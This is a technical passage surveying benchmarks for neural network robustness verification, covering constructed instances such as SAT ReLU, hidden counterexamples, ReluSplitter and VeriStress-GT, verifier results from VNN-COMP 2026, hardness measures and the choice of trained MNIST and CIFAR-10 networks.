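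The second output is essential. If every input is 1/2, every literal is 1/2 and every L is 1.5, so all the clause neurons output 0 and y₁ = 1 for any formula at all. Only y₂, which equals v/2 at that point, rules it out. (Soltanalian's construction avoids this problem with an extra neuron that makes rounding harmless.)

With v = 100 and c = 427, the network has 427 + 200 = 627 hidden neurons. In the encoding above, 527 of them are unstable: all the clause neurons and one neuron per variable. The ratio 427/100 was chosen because large random formulas change from almost always satisfiable to almost always unsatisfiable near 4.27 clauses per variable, and formulas near that point tend to be hardest for solvers. A random assignment satisfies a given clause with probability 7/8 and all 427 with probability about 1.7 × 10⁻²⁵. There are 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, so the average formula has about 220,000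 solutions. This average is misleading because a minority of formulas have huge numbers of solutions while a large share have none. At c = v = 100, the average is about 2⁸¹ and solutions are easy to find. To get hard instances, it is better to hold the ratio near 4.27 and raise v than to let c range from v to 5v.

The labels are very reliable. A SAT solver solves a random formula with 100 variables in a fraction of a second, shares no code with the verifier, and can output a proof of unsatisfiability for another program to check.

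In 2026 four tools, including α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, solved all 100 instances. Two others, NNV and n2v, each earned half the marks by finding all 50 counterexamples, but proved none of the unsat instances. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal baseline, received 14 penalties. The organisers have not yet scored tools against the known labels, but Ladner and colleagues plan to explore doing so.

### Hiding counterexamples by training

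SAT ReLU's counterexamples are evidently easy to find. Zhou and colleagues tried to hide theirs by training networks to give a wrong answer at one chosen input and correct answers wherever an attack is likely to search.

Their data are synthetic. Each centre x₀ is a random point with 10, 25 or 75 coordinates and a label chosen at random from two, and ε is 0.2 or 0.5. For half of the 20 centres per network, they plant a counterexample by moving every coordinate of x₀ by between 0.98ε and ε, so the counterexample lies close to a corner of the box. Training then minimises the sum of two terms.

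The first term makes the planted input a real counterexample. It averages

max(0, s_right − s_wrong + λ), with λ = 0.01,

over the planted inputs, where s_right and s_wrong are the scores of the correct class and the chosen wrong class. The term falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01. The usual cross-entropy loss would keep widening the lead, and a clear lead is easier for an attack to find.

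The second term is adversarial training, which runs a PGD attack on every centre and trains the network to classify the attacked inputs correctly. The two terms conflict, and fixing one attacked input tends to undo the fix for an earlier one. Zhou and colleagues therefore train on the attacked inputs from the last 300 epochs together. In their tests on one convolutional architecture, ordinary adversarial training, which uses only the latest attack, hid no counterexamples. With the 300-epoch window, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of 10 counterexamples stayed hidden, depending on the setting.

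After training, they attacked the planted instances again with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 PGD steps and with AutoAttack, a collection of attacks, and discarded every instance on which an attack succeeded. This left 206 hidden counterexamples across 26 networks. On two networks that they examined, the planted inputs were on average only 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from the nearest correctly classified point. Anyone can confirm a counterexample without a proof by running the network on the planted input and checking that it outputs the wrong class.

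The benchmark exposed false proofs in three verifiers. On a network with an average-pooling layer, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both reported proofs for all nine instances when splitting neurons, although each instance had a hidden counterexample. Both compute bounds with the auto_LiRPA library, which returned wrong bounds without warning when pooling windows overlapped or left gaps. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The 2023 version of Marabou reported proofs of 19 of 20 false statements about transformers and all ten about a network with tanh units. Nobody has found the exact cause.

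The pooling bug is a good argument against settling disputes between verifiers by majority vote. Two of the field's best-known tools gave the same wrong answer because they shared the faulty code.

Zhou and colleagues tested how small a bug the benchmark can catch by deliberately adding bugs to α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and running them on four of the networks. When they made the verifiers discard a random share of their branch-and-bound subproblems, the first false proof appeared only once the share reached 38% to 45%. When they shrank the bounds towards the values at the centre, it appeared only once the shrinkage reached 26% to 50%. They present this as evidence that the benchmark works. It also means that a verifier could skip a third of its cases and still pass on these networks, so a clean result is weak evidence of soundness.

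Hidden counterexamples also become less useful once verifiers can find them, because a tool that finds one passes without having its proof code tested. In the original tests, the verifiers' own attacks missed most of them. The 2026 competition's version has two new networks and 60 instances. On it, α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found 45 counterexamples and received one penalty. Vibecheck found 39 counterexamples, while NeuralSAT found 13 and received eight penalties.

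### Making an existing instance harder

ReluSplitter, by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen, starts from an existing network and rewrites it so that stable neurons become unstable while the function stays the same. An identity shows how this is possible. For any number z and any threshold τ,

z = τ + ReLU(z − τ) − ReLU(τ − z).

Suppose a neuron's input z lies between 2 and 4, so the neuron is stable. Setting τ = 3 and computing z through the right-hand side before passing it on adds two neurons with inputs between −1 and 1, so both are unstable. The interval method still gets 2 to 4, but linear bounds, which were exact before, now give z − 0.5 as the best lower limit. The rewrite therefore loosens the stronger method's bounds but not the weaker one's, at least at this neuron.

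The 2026 benchmark has 120 instances, made from older VNN-COMP benchmarks such as the aircraft controllers of ACAS Xu and the MNIST classifiers of MNIST_fc. It includes original and rewritten networks, and the rewritten ones get three times the time limit of the originals. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 120 instances, with 96 unsat and 24 sat answers. SuperSimple, which attacks and then computes linear bounds without splitting, found all 24 counterexamples but proved only 28 of the 96 unsat instances.

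A rewritten instance inherits its answer from the original, as Troxell and colleagues point out, so if nobody knows the original answer, nobody knows the new one. The pair is still useful, because the two answers must agree. A verifier that returns unsat for one and sat for the other has made a mistake, and the evaluator can see this without knowing which answer is right. (Rounding can differ between the two networks, which matters when the margin is extremely small.)

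### Networks that are robust by construction

VeriStress-GT has nine constructors, each of which builds networks around a reason why they must be robust. The paired-bias channels described above are one. Another, called MEAP (for "mutually exclusive activation patterns"), uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be inactive. For a direction w and a small γ > 0, the pair has inputs

z₁ = γ + w·(x − x₀) and z₂ = γ − w·(x − x₀).

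The two inputs always add up to 2γ, so the larger is at least γ. The score of the correct class is found by taking the larger output in each pair, then the smallest of these across all pairs. The other scores are 0, so the margin is at least γ everywhere.

Both neurons are nevertheless unstable whenever γ is less than ε times the sum of the absolute values of w. If γ = 0.1 and that product is 1, each neuron's input ranges from −0.9 to 1.1. A verifier that treats the neurons separately must allow for both outputting 0 at once, which never happens. The network also needs further ReLUs to compute the maxima and minima, which loosens the bounds again. With two pairs, plain interval arithmetic gives a lower limit of −2.2 for a margin that is never below 0.1. If the network adds further pairs one at a time, each lowers the limit by another 2.2.

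The input-corner constructor relies on convexity. Each wrong class gets a score h(x) − β, where h is a sum of ReLUs with non-negative weights, and the correct class gets 0. Such a sum is convex, so it reaches its maximum over a box at a corner. The builder evaluates h at every corner and sets β to the largest value plus γ, which guarantees a margin of at least γ. To limit the number of corners, the builder lets h depend on only a few inputs; ten inputs give 1,024 corners. A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately cannot use this argument, and the builder can place thousands of ReLUs at the point where they switch.

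Exact-radius instances need no special structure. For each wrong class, a mixed-integer solver finds the smallest change to the input that makes that class's score equal the correct class's score. The size of the smallest change across all wrong classes is the critical radius. An instance is unsat for any ε below this radius and sat for any ε above it, so the builder can produce both kinds from one network and set ε as close to the critical radius as the solver's accuracy allows.

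One of the remaining constructors has a first layer that maps the whole box to a single point, so the rest of the network can be any size. Another has convolutional layers that each shrink any change to their input. Two more use attention layers. The last uses polynomials instead of ReLUs. For this one, Troxell and colleagues search the box for a point on the decision boundary from 50 random starts and keep the instance if they find none. The search can miss such a point, so 22 of the 225 instances in their study have no proven answer.

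### What happened when five verifiers ran on them

Troxell and colleagues ran five verifiers on the 225 instances, with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. They also ran them on MNIST_fc and on oval21, a set of trained convolutional networks, with a limit of 360 seconds. The table shows how many instances each verifier solved correctly.

| Instances | α,β-CROWN | Marabou | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | nnenum |
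|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAP | 13/14 | 2/14 | 6/14 | 14/14 | 0/14 |
| Exact radius | 19/31 | 19/31 | 27/31 | 19/31 | 24/31 |
| Input corner | 19/22 | 12/22 | 19/22 | 19/22 | 0/22 |
| Paired biases | 36/46 | 34/46 | 35/46 | 36/46 | 31/46 |
| Box mapped to a point | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 |
| Shrinking layers | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| Attention (two constructors) | 35/35 | 0/35 | 35/35 | 17/35 | 0/35 |
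| Polynomial | 16/22 | 0/22 | 11/22 | 0/22 | 0/22 |
| MNIST_fc (trained) | 41/90 | 38/90 | 35/90 | 47/90 | 37/90 |
| oval21 (trained) | 15/30 | 20/30 | 18/30 | 8/30 | 3/30 |

Most of the zeros mean that the tool could not read the network, but PyRAT's zero on polynomials means it ran out of time.

Verifiers that did well on constructed networks did not always do well on trained ones. PyRAT solved all 14 MEAP instances, in 21 seconds on average, and the most MNIST_fc instances (47 of 90), but only 8 of 30 on oval21. Marabou solved two MEAP instances but the most on oval21, with 20. The hardware may explain part of this, since the study used a 32-core CPU server, whereas α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and PyRAT all chose machines with a GPU for VNN-COMP 2026.

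Adding up the 225 results would also be a mistake, because nearly a quarter of the suite does not show which verifier is better. All five tools solved all 50 instances with shrinking layers, and the four tools that could read the five networks that map the box to a point solved all of those. They averaged between 3.6 and 5.6 seconds on these five networks, even with up to 50 layers after the mapping, so size alone is no obstacle.

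Every instance in the study was labelled unsat, but Marabou falsely reported sat five times, NeuralSAT twice and nnenum once. Troxell and colleagues attribute many of these errors to numerical tolerances. Several verifiers failed when ε was 0.999 times the critical radius. If that radius is 0.05, the nearest counterexample lies only 0.00005 outside the box, and a solver that tolerates constraint violations of up to 0.0001 will accept it. An evaluator can catch such an error by checking whether the returned input lies inside the exact box, as VNN-COMP has done since 2026.

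A separate test exposed the more serious error. A verifier that returned "unsat" for every file would score 225 out of 225 on this suite, so Troxell and colleagues also generated exact-radius instances with ε above the critical radius, where the correct answer is "sat". One verifier, which they do not name, returned "unsat" for some of these. Local robustness fails if any wrong class can outscore the correct one. The verifier checked the classes in turn, but its mixed-integer routine returned only the result for the last class. If class 3 could outscore the correct class but class 9, checked last, could not, the routine returned "unsat". The corrected routine returns "sat" as soon as it finds a class that can outscore the correct one, and "unsat" only after ruling out every wrong class.

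### Measuring why an instance is hard

A timeout does not reveal what defeated the verifier. Troxell and colleagues propose five measures that anyone can compute without running a verifier:

- **Smallest sampled margin, M:** the lowest margin among many inputs sampled from the box.
- **Relative interval gap, G:** (M − L)/(|M| + η), where L is the lower limit from the interval method and η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the MEAP example with two pairs, it is (0.1 + 2.2)/0.1 = 23.
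- **Unstable fraction, U:** the share of neurons that interval bounds cannot show to be stable. For smooth activations, it is the share whose slope varies by more than a set amount.
- **Local-region complexity, A:** the logarithm of the number of different gradients among the samples, after scaling and rounding. It is 0 if the margin behaves like one linear function.
- **Effective gradient dimension, d:** (sum of absolute gradient entries)² divided by the sum of squared entries, averaged over the samples. It is 1 if a single input matters and k if k inputs matter equally.

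On MNIST_fc, the last 16 instances have G of at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude above the rest. Troxell and colleagues conclude that loose bounds are the main obstacle there. On oval21, instances 10 to 16 have d above 1,000, more than twice any value on MNIST_fc, and at most two verifiers solved each of them. Across all benchmarks, a high unstable fraction had little effect on timeouts when d was small.

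These readings are plausible, but the measures have flaws. The value of d cannot exceed the number of inputs, which is 784 for MNIST, so no MNIST instance could reach 1,000 however hard it was. The contrast with oval21 therefore partly reflects image size. U relies on interval bounds, so on wide random networks it can badly overstate the difficulty for a verifier with better bounds. Multiplying the last layer by 100 changes M but makes the instance no easier. The researchers also considered 22 other measures and dropped many because they correlated poorly with running time, so the remaining five need testing on benchmarks that were not used to choose them.

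The measures are more convincing when the builder controls what makes an instance hard. In the polynomial networks, α,β-CROWN solved five out of five instances at every input size from 50 to 300 and every width from 50 to 500. Raising the polynomial's degree from 16 to 22 cut this to two out of five, and reducing the box's distance from a known boundary point from 0.005 to 0.0001 cut it to one out of five.

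### Special tricks and exact scores

An obvious objection to all these benchmarks is that they reward tricks. A verifier can defeat the twin-stream design by merging identical neurons, and MEAP by detecting that two inputs have a constant sum. Neither trick is likely to help with a trained classifier. Verifiers already specialise in this way to some extent. The TLL verifier can enter only one benchmark, and SobolBox, which has a mode for networks with binary inputs that rounds its samples to 0 and 1, found 49 of the 50 counterexamples in SAT ReLU.

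Zhou and colleagues defend their benchmark by comparing it to fuzzing, in which software testers feed a program strange inputs to make it fail. Fuzzing is useful even when the inputs are unrealistic, because it exposes real bugs. The benchmark's networks are kept small also to help expose bugs, since a faulty verifier would probably time out on a large network before it could return a false proof.

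This answer works only for soundness. A sound verifier must be right about every network it accepts, so one false proof shows that a verifier is unsound, even if the network is absurd. The pooling error, for example, would have affected any classifier with the same kind of layer. The objection still holds for speed and strength, and the results for PyRAT and Marabou support it. A benchmark builder should therefore report errors on constructed networks separately and leave solved counts on those networks out of any overall ranking.

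Exact-radius instances come closest to meeting both demands, since they use an ordinary trained network and provide equal numbers of sat and unsat answers. However, the label depends on a mixed-integer solver, which some verifiers also use and which has tolerances of its own, so an ε very close to the critical radius may test the solver's rounding as much as the verifier. The solver also has to finish, which limits network size. Troxell and colleagues kept to 50 inputs, five classes and two hidden layers of at most 100 neurons, which is far smaller than even the MNIST classifiers regularly used as benchmarks.

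## Choosing trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers

Exact-radius instances need networks small enough for a mixed-integer solver to finish. For larger networks, evaluators usually use classifiers trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10. König, Bosman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* that such classifiers are the most common benchmarks in work on local robustness. But two classifiers with the same layers can produce very different instances if they were trained differently.

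### Why the two datasets persist

Researchers choose trained MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers largely for convenience. They have published many trained networks for both datasets, and König and colleagues collected 79 of them from public repositories, 38 for CIFAR-10 and 41 for MNIST. Anyone who reuses these networks can compare a new verifier with older results.

The images are also small enough to keep computing time manageable, though König and colleagues still needed about 16 CPU-years and one GPU-year to run eight verifiers. With larger images, fewer instances can be run in the same time. In the 2026 competition, a benchmark built on VGGNet-16, a classifier with 150,528 inputs, fitted only 18 instances into six hours. The CORA benchmark has 180 instances, with time limits that add up to an hour and a half.

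The habit of testing on MNIST and CIFAR-10 lets developers overfit their tools. VNN-COMP participants see the benchmarks beforehand and can adjust their tools to them, so a gain on a familiar MNIST network may come partly from tuning. For this reason, König and colleagues ran every tool with its default settings, which a practitioner would probably also use. The habit also makes evaluations narrow. Five of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track of the 2026 competition still draw on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but the others include aircraft controllers, malware classifiers and power-grid models, whose inputs and properties are very different from those of noisy digit images.

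### Architecture and accuracy

A network's architecture determines which verifiers can run on it. König and colleagues sorted their networks by layer type and ran each tool only on the types it supports. All five of their CPU verifiers supported plain ReLU networks, but only Marabou supported ReLU networks with max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each small patch of their input. On those networks, Marabou solved 5 of 400 MNIST instances and none of 100 CIFAR-10 instances. A benchmark that combines results for these types into one total would mostly measure which file formats and layers each tool supports.

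The choice also involves network size. Xu, Shriver and colleagues varied one feature of small MNIST networks at a time in *Systematic Generation of Diverse Benchmarks for DNN Verification*. In networks with four layers and 16, 64 or 256 neurons in total, adding neurons could increase the running time of the verifier Planet. In networks with 256 neurons spread over one, two or four layers, adding layers could have the same effect. Changing the image size affected how many properties the verifier BaB settled, but not how many Reluplex settled. The experiments show that each feature can matter for some verifier, but they do not rank the features.

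Any robustness result should be reported with the network's accuracy, because a useless network can be perfectly robust. A classifier that outputs "three" for every image has no counterexamples around any image of a three, and a verifier will prove this almost instantly. Less extreme trade-offs between accuracy and robustness are common. In the 2026 benchmark challenging_certified_training, a CIFAR-10 network trained for a noise radius of 2/255 classifies 83.54% of test images correctly, compared with 57.19% for one trained for 8/255.

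### What training changes

The three usual training methods differ in where they measure the classification loss:

- **Standard training** minimises the loss at the training image x₀.
- **Adversarial training** minimises it at the worst input that a PGD attack finds in the box around x₀.
- **Certified training** minimises an upper limit on the loss over the whole box. In the interval version, the trainer takes the lower bound on the correct class's score and the upper bounds on all other scores, and computes the ordinary loss from those.

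Their effect on difficulty can be seen from two quantities, the true worst-case margin m in the box and the relaxation gap g. A verifier that does not split computes the lower bound m − g on the margin. If m is clearly negative, an attack will probably find a counterexample in seconds. If m is greater than g, the bounds prove the property at once. If m is positive but no greater than g, no counterexample exists but the bounds are too loose to prove it, so the verifier has to split. Most slow instances either fall in this range or have m just below zero and a counterexample that the attack misses.

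Standard training does nothing to raise m, so it tends to produce sat instances at the usual noise radii. Adversarial training raises m but does not specifically encourage a small g, so on many instances the network is robust but proving it takes a lot of computation. Certified training raises m − g directly by making the network more robust, its bounds tighter, or both.

An older result shows how large g can be on networks not trained for verification. In *Enabling Certification of Verification-Agnostic Networks via Memory-Efficient Semidefinite Programming* (2020), Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues raised the share of test images proven to be classified correctly and robustly from 1% to 88% on an MNIST network and from 6% to 40% on a CIFAR-10 network. The gains came entirely from better bounds on the same networks, and the weaker bounds had made the MNIST network look almost completely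 fragile.

Raw margins are a poor measure of training's effect because they change with the scale of the weights. To compare training methods, an evaluator should divide the margin at x₀ by the sum of its absolute partial derivatives with respect to the input. If no neuron changes state in the box, the result is the radius at which the margin reaches zero. For an MNIST image with a margin of 8 and an average absolute derivative of 0.1 over the 784 pixels, this radius is 8/78.4, or about 0.1.

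Interval bounds depend on how the weights are arranged, even when the function stays the same. Suppose two neurons are always active and compute x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the output adds them to get 2x₁. With a noise radius of ε, each neuron has an interval of half-width 2ε, so the interval method gives the output a half-width of 4ε. If both neurons computed x₁ instead, the method would give 2ε, which is exact. Certified training with intervals favours the second arrangement. Untrained networks as wide as those in CORA, with 250 neurons per layer, multiply interval widths about ninefold per layer, so this training has a lot to correct.

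Linear bounds are exact for both arrangements because the neurons are stable. For these bounds, and for branch and bound, the share of unstable neurons matters more. Training can lower that share by reducing how much noise changes a neuron's input or by pushing the input further from zero. Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues did this deliberately in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (2018) by adding a penalty for neurons whose lower and upper bounds have opposite signs. They found that making the weights sparse was enough on its own to make some intractable verification problems tractable. The stability penalty then made verification another 4 to 13 times faster.

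### One architecture, several training methods

To measure the effect of training, a benchmark has to hold everything else constant. The small MNIST networks NOR-MNIST, ADV-MNIST and LPD-MNIST allow this because they share one architecture, with 100 neurons per layer, but were produced by standard, adversarial and certified training respectively. The certified training for LPD-MNIST used the dual of a linear relaxation instead of intervals.

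CORA extends the idea to nine networks, each with seven layers of 250 neurons. Each of the three datasets has one network from standard training, one from interval training, and one from set-based training, a newer certified method. The benchmark has 60 property files for its 180 instances, so each file is apparently used with three networks. If so, the three training methods are tested on the same images, which is a good way to compare them.

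The 2026 results do not show that comparison, because Ladner and colleagues report one total for all nine networks. The total mostly reflects how easy the counterexamples are to find. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each solved 152 instances, 127 sat and only 25 unsat. SuperSimple, the minimal baseline, solved only five fewer. Nearly all the instances are therefore either easy or too hard for the leading tools to solve within about 30 seconds. The organisers have published the result files, so a researcher could separate the results by network and make the comparison that the benchmark was built for.

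Challenging_certified_training covers the opposite case, where certified training still leaves verification difficult. Its six convolutional networks come from MTL-IBP, a method that minimises

(1 − κ) × adversarial loss + κ × interval loss,

with κ between 0 and 1. A small κ leaves more freedom to fit the data but tightens the bounds less. Konstantin Kaulen, who proposed the benchmark, first ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images per network, with 1,000 seconds for each. The last column below adds the timeouts to the certified accuracy, which gives the highest value that certified accuracy could reach if every timeout turned out to be robust.

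| Dataset and ε | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts | Highest possible certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% | 36.83% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% | 35.92% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% | 30.17% |
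| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% | 32.36% |

At 2/255, the wide CIFAR-10 network's certified accuracy is almost six points lower than the normal network's, but its timeout rate is nearly eight points higher. The wide network could therefore be more robust, even though the verifier was unable to prove it. Certified accuracy depends on both the network and the verifier, so a ranking of training methods can change when verifiers improve.

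The networks trained and tested at 8/255 time out far less often than those at 2/255, so a larger noise radius does not always make a benchmark harder. A plausible reason is that robustness at the larger radius requires tighter bounds, which the training achieves by sacrificing accuracy.

For the competition, Kaulen drew ten instances per network from four bands of α,β-CROWN's running time, and three of the ten had timed out. Timeouts make up 30% of the benchmark but only 5% of the original runs, so the competition scores are a poor guide to how often these networks are hard to verify. With an average limit of six minutes, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, Vibecheck 33, NeuralSAT 20 and PyRAT 16. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples but no proofs. This benchmark separates strong verifiers much better than CORA does, though Kaulen used α,β-CROWN's running times to select the instances.

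A comparison of training methods is hard to interpret if the networks also differ in other ways, as the competition's two CIFAR-10 vision transformers do. One had only adversarial training, while the other also had an interval loss with a weight of 0.01. The second also has three layers instead of two and smaller image patches, and its training used half the noise radius. If verifiers do better on one of them, we can't tell which of these differences is responsible.

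### How many copies to train

Training normally starts from random weights, so repeating the same procedure produces a different network each time. Xu and colleagues trained one MNIST architecture ten times and ran the verifier Planet on the same ten properties for each network. The number of properties Planet proved or disproved varied between networks.

In their larger experiment, they generated 30 verification problems from an MNIST classifier and trained five copies of the network for each problem. Neurify solved an average of 22.0 problems, with a standard deviation of 1.1 across the copies. ERAN with its DeepPoly method solved 21.0, with a standard deviation of 0.9. If the two results are treated as independent, the difference of 1.0 has a standard error of about 0.6, which is too large to rank one verifier above the other. Planet solved 7.0, so it would rank behind both with any reasonable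 number of copies.

In 2020, Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues used 16 retrained networks per architecture in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*. With 16 copies and the same spread, the standard error in the example would fall to about 0.35. An evaluator can gain further precision by comparing the two verifiers on each copy, since a copy that is unusually hard for one is often hard for the other.

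CORA has one network for each combination of dataset and training method, taken from the first evaluation run of an earlier study. If the set-based MNIST network is easier to verify than the interval-trained one, the cause could be the training method or that particular run. Challenging_certified_training also has only one copy of each network, so a difference between its normal and wide versions could likewise come from the width or from the particular run.

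Training extra copies of small networks takes much less time than verifying them. Xu and colleagues spent 24.3 hours generating and training the networks for their MNIST benchmark, and 401.8 hours running nine verifiers on them. When verification time is limited and the conclusion is meant to apply to the architecture or the training method, it is usually better to verify fewer images on each of five copies than to spend all the time on one. Extra copies don't help if the question is about one particular network that someone intends to use.

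### Small trained networks as a middle course

An evaluator who wants trained weights but also needs to control depth and width can train very small classifiers. Ueda and colleagues did this to find out why semidefinite verifiers fail on deep networks. They shrank MNIST images to 5 × 5 pixels and trained networks with 20 neurons per layer, at depths from 2 to 16. At each depth, they trained five networks and used ten images, for a total of 50 instances.

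The small size allowed Ueda and colleagues to calculate with 512 bits of precision instead of the usual 64, which they needed because the effect they were looking for is easily confused with rounding error. A semidefinite verifier optimises over a matrix whose eigenvalues must not be negative. Its solver works reliably only if some allowed matrix has eigenvalues that are all strictly positive, and they call the loss of such matrices interior-point vanishing. For each instance, they set up a separate problem to find the largest possible value of the smallest eigenvalue. Such a matrix exists exactly when this value is positive.

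On MNIST, the solver finished 98% of these feasibility problems at each depth from 2 to 8, then 18% at depth 10, 2% at depth 12 and none at depth 16. These percentages count feasibility problems, not proofs of robustness. Among the problems the solver finished, the average value fell from about 0.00002 at depth 2 to 0.0000000035 at depth 8. The same experiment on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, gave nearly the same pattern.

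Part of the explanation is that a neuron outputting 0 for every input in the box puts a zero on the diagonal of the matrix, and a matrix with a zero there cannot have only positive eigenvalues. The verifier therefore has to find and remove every such neuron first, which fast bounds cannot guarantee. A neuron with very small incoming weights and bias has nearly the same effect.

Earlier semidefinite verifiers added bounds for each hidden neuron, which made them less successful on deep networks. Ueda and colleagues removed these bounds and tested the resulting verifier on full-size MNIST images, again with 20 neurons per layer. At ten layers, it solved 100% of cases, compared with 14% and 2% for two earlier methods, and removing the bounds hardly loosened the final limit. At 16 layers, it solved 66%, while both earlier methods solved none. A benchmark with only shallow networks would not have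 shown that the extra bounds were harmful.

Depth was the main thing that changed, so this design provides good evidence that depth causes the failure. But narrow networks with 16 layers can also be hard to train, so anyone who copies the design should report accuracy at every depth to rule out that the deepest networks failed to learn.

To check whether the problem occurs outside their own small networks, Ueda and colleagues also tested NOR-MNIST, ADV-MNIST, LPD-MNIST and a nine-layer adversarially trained network, and found smallest eigenvalues at or near zero in all four. They conclude that the training method is not the cause. The check is useful but limited, because it used one instance per network and so cannot show whether training makes the problem more or less common. It also used ordinary precision, and even the two-layer networks in the main experiment had smallest eigenvalues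 of only about 0.00002, so "near zero" does not clearly distinguish a vanished interior from a very small one.

### Which images to keep

If the network misclassifies x₀, then x₀ is a counterexample, and every verifier with a basic attack will find it. Benchmarks therefore usually keep only correctly classified images. This matters most for CIFAR-10 networks with strong robust training. The network with 57.19% accuracy, for example, would misclassify about 43 of 100 random test images.

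The filtered results also don't show the network's accuracy, so the evaluator has to report it separately. The same network has a certified accuracy of 35.49% over all test images and 62% over the images it classifies correctly. For the normal CIFAR-10 network at 2/255, the corresponding figures are 66.04% and 79%. Both ways of counting are legitimate, but a reader needs to know which one a paper uses.

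A comparison of several networks can test each one on the images it classifies correctly, or test them all on the images that every network classifies correctly. The shared set makes the comparison fairer because every network is tested on the same images. But it also favours easy images, and more so as more networks are added. For the two CIFAR-10 networks above, the shared set can contain at most 57% of the test images. To compare training methods, I would use the shared set and add the results on each network's own set as a check.

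 The images should come from the test set, because a network tends to have larger margins on images it was trained on.

Some evaluators go further and drop images that are too easy or too hard for a verifier. That choice depends on the noise radius.

### Selection bias in the choice of networks

Researchers who pick their own networks can unintentionally favour their own method. König and colleagues note that researchers often create benchmarks just to evaluate the method at hand, and compare it with other methods chosen for unclear reasons. Several research groups can then each claim to have the best method without having compared their methods with each other.

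To remedy this, they collected many networks from earlier papers and verified 100 images on each. At ε = 0.012, the five CPU verifiers together solved 1,913 of 2,500 instances on MNIST networks with plain ReLU layers, but only 42 were solved by all five. On the corresponding CIFAR-10 networks, the verifiers together solved 972 of 2,500 instances, and none were solved by all five.

The rankings also changed between datasets. VeriNet solved 1,799 MNIST instances and nnenum solved 1,754, while Neurify solved 871. Neurify solved the most CIFAR-10 instances, 915, compared with 841 for VeriNet and 76 for nnenum. A study that used only one of the datasets would have rated nnenum either among the best tools (MNIST) or as the worst (CIFAR-10).

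Running several verifiers side by side is worthwhile, but in König and colleagues' MNIST tests the best one solved most of what the group solved. All five tools together solved 114 more instances than VeriNet alone, a gain of about 6%. To measure how verifiers complement each other, König and colleagues counted how many solved instances would be lost if one tool were removed from the group. Neurify had the largest share of this loss on MNIST, 25%, although it came fourth by instances solved. Based on the published shares, removing Neurify would lose at most about 34 of the 2,500 instances. König and colleagues conclude that the leading verifiers strongly complement each other, but these results support a milder conclusion.

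The datasets differ because of their mix of sat and unsat instances. Of the MNIST instances that the CPU verifiers solved, 1,744 were unsat and 169 sat. On CIFAR-10, 26 were unsat and 946 sat. The study therefore mainly tests proving properties on MNIST and finding counterexamples on CIFAR-10. Similarly, three GPU verifiers returned unsat for 2,180 of 2,308 answers on MNIST and 102 of 2,364 on CIFAR-10.

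Even if every instance the GPU verifiers left unsolved were unsat, fewer than 10% of the CIFAR-10 instances would be robust at 0.012. CIFAR-10 networks can be more robust than this, since the normal network trained for 8/255 (about 0.031) is provably robust on 35% of test images at that larger radius. The networks in König and colleagues' collection were evidently trained much less for robustness, at least at 0.012. A large collection from the literature reduces the influence of any one author, but it still reflects the training methods that earlier authors preferred.

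Xu and colleagues avoid collecting networks altogether. Their generator, GDVB, starts from one real network and property and changes them systematically. Testing every combination of features would be too expensive, so GDVB makes sure that every allowed *pair* of settings occurs at least once. Suppose the number of neurons, convolutional layers and fully connected layers can each be 100% or 50% of the original. There are eight combinations, but four are enough to cover all pairs:

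| Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. The saving grows quickly with more features. GDVB's standard settings cover seven features, including image size, noise radius and the choice of image, each with five or six levels. These give 112,500 combinations before exclusions, but a benchmark built from DAVE-2, a network that steers a car, needed only 44 problems.

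GDVB trains each altered network to imitate the original so that accuracy stays similar across the benchmark. The results can show which kinds of network a verifier handles well or poorly. Reluplex, for example, coped with several fully connected layers but struggled with convolutional layers and large networks. Pairwise coverage is less suited to measuring how much one feature matters, because several features change between any two problems. To measure that, an evaluator still has to vary the feature alone.

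GDVB's seven features do not include the training method, although evidence from certified training suggests that it matters as much as many of them. Adding it as an eighth feature with three levels (standard, adversarial and certified) should require few extra problems, if any, because the minimum number of problems depends mainly on the two features with the most levels, which here have six each.

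## Setting the noise radius

The noise radius is the easiest to change of the seven features that GDVB varies, because changing it doesn't require a new network. It also largely determines how hard an instance is to verify.

### Where the hard instances lie

A larger box contains every smaller box with the same centre, so the worst-case margin cannot rise as ε grows. The answer therefore changes from unsat to sat exactly once, at the critical radius, the smallest radius at which a counterexample exists. The relaxation gap usually widens as ε grows because more neurons become unstable, so the lower bound that a verifier computes reaches zero at a smaller radius than the true margin does.

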